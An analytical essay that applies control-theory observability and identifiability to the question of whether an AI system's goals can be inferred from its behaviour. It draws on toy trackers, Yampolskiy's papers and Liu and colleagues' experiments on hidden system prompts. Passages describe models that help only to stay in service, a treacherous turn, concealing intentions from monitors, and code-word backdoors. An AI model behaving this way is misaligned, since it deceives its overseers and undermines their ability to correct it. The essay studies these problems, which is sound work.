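# Can an AI system's goals be observed from its behaviour?

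## What would it mean for an AI system's goal to be observable?

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a system is observable if someone who records its inputs and outputs for a finite time can work out its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 with systems like aircraft and chemical reactors in mind, where instruments can measure only some of the quantities that matter. An AI system's goal, meaning an internal objective that helps determine its choices, may be another quantity that has to be inferred. Control theory doesn't settle whether a given model has a goal, but it can be used to work out what an observer could learn about the goal if it had one.

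People want to know an AI system's goals because it might behave well for reasons its makers would reject. One model might help users because helping is its goal, while another might help in order to stay in service. The two could give the same answers as long as both goals call for the same behaviour.

### State, input and output

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman begins with a physical object that somebody wants to control, such as a car. Its inputs are the quantities one can change, like the position of the accelerator or the steering wheel. Its outputs are the quantities one can measure directly, like the speed on the speedometer. Its state is the smallest set of numbers one needs at a given moment to predict what the system will do next, given its future inputs. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) gives the state of a set of moving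 particles as their positions and momenta, because how the particles came to have them makes no difference to what follows. He adds that the state is always an abstract quantity, which by definition nobody can measure directly.

An AI system's inputs would be prompts, images and the results of tool calls. Its outputs would be its text, its actions and anything else an observer records.

Kalman defines observability for weighted sums of a system's state variables. Such a sum is observable if an observer can determine its exact initial value by measuring the system's output over some finite interval. The system is completely observable if every such sum is observable. The distinction between observing one quantity and observing all of them is useful for goals, because someone who wants to know what a system is aiming at doesn't need to reconstruct everything else about it.

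Textbooks often define observability in terms of states that can't be told apart by their outputs. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) calls a starting state unobservable if it leads to the same outputs as the zero state, whatever the input. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) calls two states indistinguishable if the outputs that follow from them are the same at all later times. A claim that two states are indistinguishable should specify a set of inputs, because the states can produce the same outputs for every input in that set but different outputs for an input outside it.

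### The rank test

For linear systems there is a mechanical way to check. Suppose the system moves in steps, and write

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t)

where x is a list of n state variables, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A fixes how each state leads to the next, B how the input enters, and C which parts of the state reach the sensor. Set the input to zero for the moment. The first reading is then C x(0), the second is CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. Stack C, CA, CA² and the rest up to CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another and the result is the observability matrix. The readings equal this matrix times the unknown starting state, which makes the whole problem a set of simultaneous equations in n unknowns. They have a single solution exactly when the matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent of one another.

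The stack stops at CAⁿ⁻¹ because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Boyd (2012) concludes in *Observability and state estimation* that if any number of time steps would reveal the starting state, n steps are enough. He also shows that setting the input to zero loses no generality, because a known input adds a known amount to each reading, which the observer can subtract. So if the observer already has a linear system's matrices, choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help to reveal the starting state.

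If the rank is less than n, some nonzero state z produces zero output. Adding z to the true state leaves the output unchanged, so no signal processing of any kind, as Boyd puts it, can recover the state.

### The tracker

A small example, "the tracker", illustrates the test. A system sits at position x on a line. At each step it moves by k(g − x), a fraction k of its distance to a hidden target g. If k = 0.5, g = 8 and the system starts at 0, its positions are 0, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The observer knows k, sees the position, and tries to work out g.

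We can treat the target as a second state variable that never changes. With matrices written row by row, this gives A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]], and C = [1, 0] because the sensor reads only position. Then CA = [0.5, 0.5], and the observability matrix is [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]]. Its rank is 2, so two readings are enough to determine both the position and the target. The second reading is half the first plus half the target, so the target g is twice the second reading minus the first, which is 2 × 4 − 0 = 8. Although the sensor doesn't measure the target, we can infer it from the readings because it affects the movement.

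For other values of k, the lower row becomes [1 − k, k], and the rank is 2 unless k is zero. A tracker with k = 0 stays where it is, so every target fits its record equally well. Kalman's 1963 paper generalises this case by separating the part of any linear system that its inputs and outputs determine from the parts they do not.

The timing of the readings can matter as much as the sensor. Dahleh and colleagues describe a particle that swings back and forth, with a sensor that reads only its position. Two readings are normally enough to work out its velocity. But if the interval between readings is a whole multiple of half the swing's period, every later reading equals the first or its negative, and taking more readings at that interval won't reveal the velocity.

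### When the rule is unknown as well

If k is also unknown and the first two readings are 0 and 4, the observer can infer only that k times the target g equals 4. The tracker could have k = 0.5 and a target of 8, or it could be slower, with k = 0.25 and a target of 16. The next reading would distinguish these cases, because it would be 6 in the first and 7 in the second.

| Reading | k = 0.5, g = 8 | k = 0.25, g = 16 |
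|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one move | 4 | 4 |
| After two moves | 6 | 7 |
| After three moves | 7 | 9.25 |

With three readings y₀, y₁ and y₂, the observer can solve for both k and the target. The ratio of the second move to the first, (y₂ − y₁)/(y₁ − y₀), equals 1 − k, which gives k. The target is then y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)/k.

The system is no longer linear, because k multiplies g and both are now unknown, but the method carries over in outline. Glad (2014), in *Observability*, writes each successive reading as a function of the starting state and the inputs so far, and collects readings until they determine the state. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, extended Kalman's programme to nonlinear systems; the matrix whose rank matters now holds the rates at which the readings change with each unknown. For the tracker, with x, g and k as the unknowns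 and three readings, the determinant of that matrix is −k²(g − x). The test fails when the determinant is zero, which happens if k = 0, as before, or if x = g, when the tracker is already at its target.

As an example of the second failure, suppose the readings are 8, 8, 8. The target may be 8 and the tracker may have reached it, or k may be zero and the target could be anything. More readings of the same sort can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the observer then pushes the tracker to 10 and lets go. If it stays at 10, k is zero. If it moves to 9 and then to 8.5, k is 0.5 and the target is 8. So the observer's choice of input can determine whether the target is identifiable when k is unknown, although it made no difference when k was known.

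Both effects also occur in models of biological processes. Villaverde describes a model in which a substance passes between two compartments. Infinitely many pairs of parameter settings yield identical outputs when the input is constant, but different outputs when the input rises steadily. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, warns that the usual software results hold for almost all starting states but can fail at a particular one. A tracker that starts at rest on its target is in a state of that kind.

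### A goal in the weights is a parameter

A neural network's weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same while the model is in use. A goal stored in the weights would therefore not change from one step to the next. Engineers would call it a parameter, because "state" usually suggests something that varies. For parameters, the term corresponding to "observable" is "identifiable", which means that only one value of the parameter fits the observable data.

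Observability and identifiability are closely related. The tracker's target was a constant, and the rank test treated it as a state variable that never changes. Villaverde applies this generally, treating every parameter as a state with no dynamics of its own, which makes identifiability a special case of observability. The conversion also works in reverse. *Leveraging mathematical models to predict and control T-cell activation*, a 2026 study of immune cells, treats unknown starting states as parameters and checks whether they are identifiable. So asking whether a goal in the weights is observable is the same as asking whether it is identifiable, provided the observer's inputs and outputs are the same in both cases.

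The tracker is an easier case than a large network because it has a single number that everyone agrees to call the target. A large network has a vast number of unlabelled weights, and a goal would have to be some function of many of them. Alsammani defines identifiability for functions of the parameters as well as for individual parameters, and a function can be identifiable even when none of its parameters is. This matters for networks because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal the individual weights, but this does not rule out using it to identify a goal.

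Villaverde describes a model of how the body regulates blood sugar, in which one parameter governs how fast cells secrete insulin and another governs how strongly insulin acts on glucose. An observer measures glucose and the mass of the secreting cells. If the first parameter is doubled and the second is halved, both measured curves stay exactly the same. The product of the two parameters is identifiable, but neither parameter is, and the insulin level is unobservable. This resembles the tracker after one move, when only the product of k and g was certain, except that here no later reading can separate the two parameters. Measuring insulin, or learning one of the parameters from another source, would help. Reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome or step and so serve as a formal stand-in for goals, show a similar ambiguity.

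A smaller ambiguity can remain when a parameter is locally identifiable, which in Alsammani's terms means that only finitely many values fit. If the tracker's sensor reports its distance from zero but not the direction, readings of 0, 4 and 6 fit a target of 8 and a target of −8, and nothing in between. An observer who has narrowed a goal down to two candidates has learned a great deal, unless the two are opposites, as they are here.

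All of these results also assume that the observer knows the form of the rule. Kalman showed that the fastest way to recover a state is to run an exact copy of the system's dynamics alongside it and correct the copy whenever its predicted output differs from the real one. Without such a copy, the observer learns much less from the readings 0, 4, 6, because they could equally come from a tracker with a target of 8 or from a device that follows a fixed list of positions and has no target. This assumption seems to me the weakest part of the analogy with AI systems.

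### Three claims that share a word

"The goal is unobservable" can mean that no input reveals it. This is what control engineers mean, and the tracker with k = 0 is an example, because its target has no effect on where it goes, no matter where or for how long you push it. Villaverde writes that any attempt to fix this by sampling more densely or for longer is bound to fail. The remedies are to add a sensor, find out some of the unknowns by other means, or change the system. This is a strong claim, and supporting it requires knowledge of how the system works.

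When people call a goal unobservable, they often mean only that no input tried so far has revealed it. The goal of the tracker at rest on its target is unobservable in this sense until somebody pushes the tracker. Even a long record of past tests can't by itself show more than this, because an untried input might reveal the goal. The next step is to try different inputs, but it is hard to know which ones.

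Or the complaint may be that the goal takes too many readings to estimate accurately. For a tracker with k = 0.01, known to the observer, that starts at 0 with a target of 8, the rank is still 2, so two readings suffice in principle. But estimating the target involves dividing the observed movement by k, so an error of 0.1 in the second reading shifts the estimate by 10, which is more than the target itself. Later readings depend more on g as the tracker approaches its target, and if their errors are independent, the estimate improves without limit as readings accumulate. The approach is slow, though, and after 300 steps the tracker is still about 0.4 short of 8.

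Modellers separate this last problem from the others by distinguishing structural from practical identifiability. Structural identifiability concerns what one could recover from perfect, noise-free measurements, while practical identifiability concerns what one can recover from finite, noisy data. A system can be structurally but not practically identifiable, a problem that better data can fix. Villaverde cites models of cancer chemotherapy in which every parameter was structurally identifiable, but the data were too poor to estimate them well, creating a risk that doctors would choose a worse treatment.

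## Does a goal matter if it never shows in behaviour?

If no input can reveal a goal, the goal has no effect on anything the observer records. For linear systems this follows from the Kalman decomposition, which separates the parts of a system that affect its output from the parts that don't. If the observer records every effect that could do harm and the system doesn't change, such a goal is harmless, but neither condition is safe to assume with AI systems.

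### The Kalman decomposition

A linear system fails the rank test when some nonzero state z adds nothing to any reading, so that Cz, CAz, CA²z and all later terms are zero. One step later, z becomes Az, which contributes CAz, CA²z and so on to the readings. These terms are also zero. A hidden component can therefore change over time, but it never moves into the part of the state that the sensor reads.

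This makes it possible to choose new state variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones, that fall into an observable group p and a hidden group h:

p(t+1) = A₁ p(t) + B₁ u(t)

h(t+1) = A₂ p(t) + A₃ h(t) + B₂ u(t)

y(t) = C₁ p(t)

The observable variables can influence the hidden ones through A₂, but no term lets the hidden variables influence the observable ones. If you deleted the middle line, the same inputs would still give the same outputs.

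Kalman introduced this decomposition together with the idea of controllability, as *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* recounts. Controllability concerns whether inputs can steer a part of the state. The full decomposition sorts the state by both properties, which gives four groups. A tracker with a couple of extra parts would have one of each:

| Part of the tracker | Can a push change it? | Does it affect the position reading? |
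|---|---|---|
| Its position | Yes | Yes |
| The target it moves towards | No | Yes |
| A counter that adds up the pushes and feeds into nothing | Yes | No |
| A stored target that is disconnected | No | No |

If we cut the link between position and target in the tracker that moves halfway to its target at each step, the matrix A becomes [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], and C is still [1, 0]. Then CA = [0.5, 0], so the observability matrix is [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]], which has rank 1. A tracker that starts at 8 now gives the readings 8, 4, 2, 1, whatever target it has stored.

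An observer who thought the target was still connected would estimate it as twice the second reading minus the first, which is 2 × 4 − 8 = 0. That estimate is wrong if the stored number is 50, but it correctly predicts everything the tracker will do. If a goal is something that helps determine a system's choices, the stored 50 isn't currently a goal, though it would become one if somebody reconnected it.

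Modellers deliberately delete parts of a model that don't affect its outputs. *Exact model reduction of combinatorial reaction networks* describes how to remove equations from a model of reacting molecules without changing the relation between its inputs and outputs. Removing equations always loses information, but modellers accept this because they assume the outputs include every quantity they care about.

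### Two goals with the same behaviour

The model whose goal is to help users and the one whose goal is to stay in service might respond in the same way to every possible input, including a message that their makers will replace them tomorrow. If so, the difference between their goals does no harm through their behaviour. If they would respond differently to some input, their goals can be distinguished in principle, but finding that input may take more tests than anyone can run.

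None of this requires the models to be linear. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so for them "the same way" has to mean "with the same probabilities".

Many of the cases that worry people involve goals that would show in behaviour on some input. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) discusses the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates until it has enough power to stop. Such a system would change its behaviour when given evidence that it has that power, so its goal can be distinguished from that of a system that would go on cooperating. But if that evidence first appears outside any test, the observer would learn about the goal by suffering the consequences.

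A system can also do things that its observer doesn't record. Suppose the tracker with the cut link also drives a second cart towards the stored target, and the sensor reads only the first cart. The target is unobservable from the readings, but it determines where the second cart ends up. A company that logs an AI agent's text but ignores its network traffic could be in the same position. The harmless half of the dilemma holds only if the two goals agree on every channel through which the system can affect anything that matters, whether or not anyone is recording it. The modellers rely on their assumption about outputs to meet this condition, but it's a much larger assumption to make about an AI agent with internet access.

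### When the system itself changes

A goal that has no effect today could have one after developers retrain the model or give it new tools or permissions. In the disconnected tracker, changing the upper-right entry of A from 0 to 0.5 reconnects the stored target. Suppose two such trackers store targets of 8 and −8, and both are at position 1 when the entry changes. Before the change, nobody could have told them apart by watching or pushing them. One step after it, the first is at 4.5 and the second at −3.5.

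The same point applies to model reduction. *Exact model reduction of combinatorial reaction networks* states that whether an equation can be removed depends only on the system's structure and the choice of inputs and outputs. Changing any of these can therefore make a removable equation necessary.

New tools and permissions give this reply weaker support. A model that gains access to a bank account usually keeps the same weights, but its inputs now include a description of the account and messages from the bank, and its outputs move real money. Testers could have given it a convincing simulated account beforehand. If its goal would lead it to steal, an input that would have revealed this already existed, and the testers' set of inputs was too narrow.

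Retraining is different because it changes the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Two models that agree on every input today could disagree after the same retraining, so the reply succeeds here. However, there is little evidence that this happens to goals. Yampolskiy quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who say that fine-tuning (further training on new data) greatly widens what a model can do and makes its behaviour harder to predict. He adds that systems that keep learning after deployment may acquire skills that nobody saw during training. Both points concern capabilities, so they support the claim about dormant goals only by analogy.

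Training could connect a stored target to behaviour that it previously had no effect on. The standard method of training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. It doesn't change a stored target that has no effect on the output, but it does adjust the weight that would connect the target to the output. Suppose the tracker's next position is half its current position plus w times the stored target, with w at zero, and its trainers want it to move from 0 to 1. They take one training step at a learning rate of 0.01, using half the squared error. If the stored target is 8, w becomes 0.08 and the tracker now moves to 0.64. If the stored target is 2, w becomes 0.02 and the tracker moves to only 0.04.

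The example also shows two limits to the worry. First, training can't have shaped a number that never affected the output. So a dormant goal that could guide behaviour effectively would need to have affected the output earlier, or developed from something that did, unless someone put it there deliberately. Second, because the two trackers responded differently to training, someone could have told them apart by retraining a copy of each.

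The same dilemma applies if we treat the model's weights as the state and the training data as inputs. Either two goals lead to the same behaviour after every possible course of training, or they lead to different behaviour after at least one. There are even more possible courses of training than prompts, so searching for one that reveals a difference isn't any easier. In practice, a clean test result applies to the version of the model that was tested, and testers need to test again after the model changes.

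### From hidden goals to lost control

Hidden goals also suggest a more ambitious argument, which concludes that nobody can control an advanced AI system at all. Written out, it runs:

1. To control a system, one must know its state.
2. An AI system's goal is part of its state.
3. Nobody can observe the goal of an advanced AI system.
4. So nobody can know the full state of an advanced AI system.
5. So nobody can control an advanced AI system.

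This chain is a reconstruction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for some of its steps, but he reaches the conclusion by other routes.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) comes closest to the first premise. Yampolskiy writes that a controller can never determine the behaviour of an unobservable state and therefore can't use it to control the system. This claim is weaker than the premise, because a controller that can't use one part of the state may still be able to control the system using the rest. He also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one.

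In his main proof, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. Either way, it isn't under explicit control. This shows that no system can carry out every possible order, but it has nothing to do with hidden goals, since it would apply equally to a system whose goals anyone could read. Engineers call a system controllable when inputs can steer it from one state to another, and a contradictory order doesn't describe a state to steer it to. Yampolskiy's standard is also very high. He asks for complete control together with complete safety, in the worst case of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he grants that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations.

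Yampolskiy argues separately that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that someone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would then be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. If this is right, observing a superintelligence's goals wouldn't be enough to predict its actions precisely. But control often requires much less than precise prediction. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but can predict that it will win, and can still unplug it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

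Yampolskiy's monitorability paper offers the closest support for the premise that nobody can observe the goal. It defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show. Yampolskiy gives many reasons for thinking people will lack this ability, including that humans react too slowly, new capabilities can appear without warning, and a system might conceal its intentions or behave differently when it detects monitoring. Only the last reason bears directly on goals, and it concerns what a system might do. He calls accurate monitoring "likely to be impossible", which is a judgement about difficulty, and he suggests partial remedies.

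One of these is to keep a complete log of a system's reasoning from the moment it starts running. Turchin, whom he quotes, points out that a system can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so that decision could still be visible in the log. This only works if people can read the logged thoughts, and Turchin adds that they can't with most current neural networks.

### Does control require knowing the state?

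Controlling a machine requires some information about it, but not necessarily its full state. *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) opens with a 1959 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that the power to change a machine's course isn't enough if people lack the information to decide when to use it. But engineers routinely control systems whose full state they don't know.

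Suppose the tracker's link is intact again, its target is 8, and someone wants to hold it at 0. A simple controller can do this using only the tracker's output, without having the target. After each reading it changes its push by minus half the reading, so a reading of 4 makes the push 2 units more negative. Starting from 0, the positions are 0, 4, 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, and the swings keep shrinking until the tracker rests at 0. The same rule would work for any target.

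The push eventually settles at −4, which exactly cancels the pull of the target. Anyone who looked at the controller could double that figure and drop the minus sign to get the target, 8. In a sense, then, the controller has ended up with a model of what it was regulating, much as Conant and Ashby's work would suggest. But it reached that number by controlling the tracker and didn't need to start with it. The number also reflects only one feature of the system, the one that mattered for the task.

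The example does show a drawback of feedback. The tracker went to 4 and stayed there for another step before it started to come back. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's observation that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfectly efficient, because it detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. This hardly matters for a room heater or a tracker, but if an AI system's first serious error could be irreversible, we need to know about its goal in advance. This seems a much better reason to care about observing goals than the general claim that control requires knowing the state.

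Knowing the goal may not be enough to control the system either. If the controller can push with a strength of at most 3, the tracker settles at 2 instead of 0, even if the controller knows the exact target. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list this kind of capacity as one of four requirements for being in control. The others are being able to set goals, keeping the goals of the different parts from conflicting too much, and having a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

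They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. So even a sound proof that nobody can control an AI system would not by itself show that people would lose control of the things it affects.

### Estimating the state

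For more complicated systems, engineers often estimate the state from the outputs and then act on the estimate. This doesn't require full observability. A linear system only needs to be detectable, which means that every unobservable part of it dies away on its own. Suppose the tracker's disconnected number loses a tenth of its value at each step, so that A is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.9]]. The rank is still 1, and the number's starting value can't be worked out from the readings. But a starting value of 8 shrinks to about 0.04 after 50 steps, so an observer who assumes the number is zero will soon be nearly right.

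If the number grew by a tenth at each step instead, it would pass 900 in the same time. In the linear model, the position reading would never show this, but in a real machine something would probably break. So engineers who want to stabilise an entire linear system from its outputs need it to be detectable. They also need the matching condition for inputs, which is that any part the inputs can't steer dies away.

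Detectability doesn't help much with goals, however, because a goal stored in a model's weights doesn't die away while the model is in use. The tracker with the constant disconnected target is neither observable nor detectable. Its position is still easy to control, because the stored target doesn't affect it, but nobody could claim to control the whole system.

When a linear system can be estimated, a result known as the separation principle makes the rest of the job easier. The observer corrects Kalman's running copy of the system by a matrix L times the gap between the actual and predicted readings. Write e for the error in the estimate. If there is no noise, then

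e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t)

The controller can't make the estimate worse, because the estimator's copy of the system receives the same input and the two effects cancel. An engineer can therefore design the estimator first, then design a controller as if the state were known exactly, and join the two. The combination will be stable if each part is. When the system has Gaussian noise and performance is measured by squared deviations, the best overall design is the best estimator (the Kalman filter) followed by the best controller for a known state, even though the actual state is uncertain.

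The separation principle holds for some classes of nonlinear systems but not in general, and neural networks are nonlinear. It can fail because actions may affect what the controller can learn. A tracker resting on its target doesn't reveal how fast it would move back if something displaced it, so a controller may have to disturb a system that looks fine in order to find out how it works. An estimator and a controller that are each good enough separately may also fail together, because the state can diverge while the estimate is poor. So the success of linear control from estimates shows that control doesn't always require knowing the state, but it doesn't guarantee that the same approach will work on a language model.

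### Perrier's case for control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) treats control theory as a source of tools rather than impossibility results, and argues that it should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier objects that much existing research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that there is no shared account of where in an AI system each safeguard acts or how safeguards affect one another.

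As a remedy, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware up to governance. For each layer, researchers would specify its state, what they can measure and what they can change. The middle layers cover training, behaviour and internal representations. Perrier describes their states as only partly observable and recommends estimating them.

A toy model connects two of these layers. The state is a list of weights w, which training updates u change at each step, and the output y is a single score for performance or safety:

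w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀ w(t) + noise

Here cᵀw is a weighted sum of the weights. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a controller chooses the updates. Perrier uses the separation principle to conclude that together they achieve the lowest possible expected cost.

The rank test shows a problem with this. Without updates or noise, the weights don't change, so A is the identity matrix and C, CA, CA² and so on are all the same row. The rank is therefore 1 however many weights there are. If the score is the sum of two weights, for example, weights of 3 and 5 give the same score as weights of 8 and 0. The difference between the two weights doesn't shrink over time, so the system isn't detectable either. Noise makes this worse. If it typically shifts the difference by 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps, the total drift after 10,000 steps will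 typically be about 10, and the score won't show it. With more than one weight and independent noise on each, the filter's uncertainty grows without limit, and the steady solution that Perrier's formulas require doesn't exist.

The developers can avoid this problem if they care only about the score, because they can then treat it as the entire state. They can read and steer the score, and keep it near its target without knowing the individual weights. This seems a fair picture of what feedback on behaviour can achieve. But if a later task depends on the difference between the weights, nothing in the earlier process has kept that difference within bounds. In the toy model, an extra sensor that read one of the weights would fix this by raising the rank to 2. Perrier allows for such readings by giving interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, its own layer.

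Critics object that large models are too complicated and nonlinear for control theory. Perrier replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds. Some methods plan only a few steps ahead and revise the plan as new readings arrive. This is a good answer to the claim that one must know the system's state exactly. But these methods still need a model of how the system behaves and a limit on that model's error, and Perrier lists building tractable and faithful models of AI agents as future work.

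## Are language models observable in the control engineer's sense?

A language model that reads and writes only text comes close to being observable in the control engineer's sense, if the observer sees all of the text. Liu, Soatto and colleagues proved this in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), to their knowledge the first analysis of language models' observability. But the state their observer recovers is the text itself and doesn't include the model's weights, where a goal acquired in training would be.

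### A window of text as the state

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, a model reads up to c of the most recent tokens, where c is the fixed length of its context window. It then adds the chosen token to the end of the window. Once the window is full, each new token replaces the oldest one.

Liu and colleagues write this loop in nearly the same form as the linear systems described earlier:

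x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t)), u(t) = π(y(t))

The state x is the list of c tokens in the window. The matrix A moves every token one place forward and discards the first, and b puts the new token u in the last place. The neural network φ maps the window to a score for each possible next token. The function π uses those scores to pick a token, for example the one with the highest score. The observer reads the tokens but not the scores.

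The context window counts as a state because, as long as the weights stay fixed, nothing else about the past affects what the model writes next. A token that has dropped out of the window can affect later output only through the tokens it led the model to write. Apart from the network, which may be very complicated, the system only shifts a list of tokens along by one place at each step.

### What the observer can recover

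Suppose the window holds three tokens and starts out as "red blue green", which the observer can't see. The model then writes "one", "two" and "three". The window now contains only those three words, and the observer has read all of them.

The main positive result extends this example to windows of any length. After t steps, the last t tokens in a window of length c are the ones the observer has just read, so after c steps the observer has read the whole window. The proof doesn't depend on what the network computes. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for models that choose tokens deterministically, but the argument also works for models that choose at random, because the observer reads whichever token the model chose.

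Kalman defined observability in terms of a system's starting state, but this theorem is about the current state. Control theorists call a system reconstructible if an observer can work out its current state. A model that always writes "yes" is reconstructible, because its window ends up full of yeses, but an observer can't tell from them what it contained at first. To get observability as well, Liu and colleagues assume that the observer sees the starting text, which makes the result trivial.

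In practice, the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a window of 1,024 tokens, and current models have much longer ones, so many conversations end before the window fills. Companies also tend to keep a system prompt, a set of instructions that users may not see, at the front of the window, so an observer who hasn't read it can't assume it will drop out.

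### Models that feed back vectors

A language model is harder to observe if it can pass itself a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. A vector can carry far more, and the observer sees only the words the model prints along the way.

Liu and colleagues represent this by setting π(y) = Ky, where K is a matrix, so that the network's output goes back into the window without being rounded to a word. They prove that for some choices of K and φ the model is neither observable nor reconstructible. To do so, they construct a network whose state, whatever text it starts from, stays within a region where the observer always reads the same word, so the observer cannot tell from the words which state in that region the network is in.

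A toy model that stores a single number, halves it at each step, and prints "yes" whenever the number is positive will print "yes" forever whether it starts at 8 or 1. From this output, an observer can't even recover what Liu and colleagues call the meaning of the starting state, which groups together all texts that a model would continue in the same way internally.

This shows only that some models of this type are unobservable. Suppose the toy model subtracts 1 at each step instead of halving, and prints "no" once the number is no longer positive. If it starts at 8, it prints "yes" eight times before the first "no", and if it starts at 3, three times. An observer who knows that it started at a whole number can work out the number by counting each "yes". But the outputs in these two cases are identical for the first three steps.

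In the proof's construction, as in the halving model, the hidden numbers never affect the words, so they resemble the tracker's disconnected target. A real model's hidden numbers would probably affect its words eventually, as in the subtracting model.

### Experiments with hidden system prompts

The rank test can't be used to check real models, because it needs states that vary smoothly and tokens come from a finite list. Checking every possible window isn't feasible either, since GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10 to the power of 4,800 different full windows. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled hidden system prompts and counted how many led to identical text.

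They used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Both are small and old by current standards. The user's prompts were sentences from a standard collection used in sentiment analysis, and the model always picked the highest-scoring token. The researchers gave each model one extra slot at the front of the window, which the user couldn't see, and filled it in four ways:

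- **Type 1:** the slot holds one fixed token.
- **Type 2:** it holds one fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens.
- **Type 3:** it holds a memory, which the model overwrites at each step with a blend of the m tokens it currently scores highest.
- **Type 4:** it holds a running average of such blends over all the steps so far.

For the first two types, the observer had to tell apart 100 possible contents of the slot. For the memory types, the observer knew what the slot held at the start but not the number m, which could be anything from 1 to 20. The table gives the largest share of hidden trajectories (sequences of the network's internal values) that produced the same text when the observer could read up to 100 tokens of output.

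| Hidden slot | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Type 2, fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| Type 3, one-step memory | About 80% | About 30% |
| Type 4, running average | Not observable | Not observable |

The output was long enough for every Type 2 vector to produce its own text in principle, because ten tokens of text allow more combinations than there are ways to choose ten tokens to average. But many of the hidden settings didn't change which token scored highest. If one setting gives a token a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same thing in both cases. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities would show the difference over enough runs, but Liu and colleagues left that case for later work.

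The choice of user prompt made a large difference. In a further experiment on GPT-2, with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, the researchers used an optimisation procedure to search for the prompt that best separated them. The largest group with identical text fell to about 1% of the reachable set (all the trajectories that the hidden tokens could produce), or around ten of the 1,000. The optimised prompt separated the tokens better than every prompt the researchers had written by hand, including a direct request to print the first token. But an ordinary user couldn't have typed it, because it consisted of vectors instead of words.

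It is not known whether a better prompt could separate all 1,000. The preprint *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) says that the search targeted only a difference in the first token after the prompt, so there may be room for improvement. The experiments also considered one user prompt at a time, whereas a real observer could try several.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current products. Real system prompts can run to pages and are meant to change what a model does, so their presence should usually be easier to detect than a single extra token, though their exact wording might be harder to recover.

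### What about the weights?

The theorem concerns a particular trained model, whose weights Liu and colleagues treat as given. They call identifiability "moot" for their purposes because they are not asking which model produced the text, but identifiability is the main question for someone who wants to know a trained model's goal.

To include the weights w in the state, we can treat them like the tracker's target, as a variable that never changes:

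x(t+1) = A x(t) + b π(φ(x(t), w))

w(t+1) = w(t)

An observer who has read everything in the window knows x completely, but learns about the weights w only from the model's choices. Each step shows only that a model with these weights, given this window, chose this token. Any set of weights that would have produced the same choices still fits the record. So a model can be observable in Liu and colleagues' sense while the observer still cannot tell whether it helps users because helping is its goal or in order to stay in service.

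Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that current models, if restricted to text and given no hidden prompts, can't serve as Trojan horses, meaning systems that conceal harmful behaviour. Their theorem rules out hiding instructions in the context window from someone who has read it. But a developer could train a model to misbehave when a certain code word appears, and an observer could read every token in that model's window without learning this. Liu and colleagues mention elsewhere that spare capacity in a model's weights might conceal such instructions.

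A developer who has the weights can calculate every activation by running a copy of the model on the same text, so nothing in the model is hidden from them in the control engineer's sense. They would still need to work out which of those numbers, if any, amount to a goal.

### Written reasoning as an output

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These tokens go into the context window and affect what comes next, so they are part of the state. A user who sees only the final answer is missing part of the state, much as a user who can't see the system prompt is. An observer who also sees the reasoning sees more of the state, and perhaps all of it.

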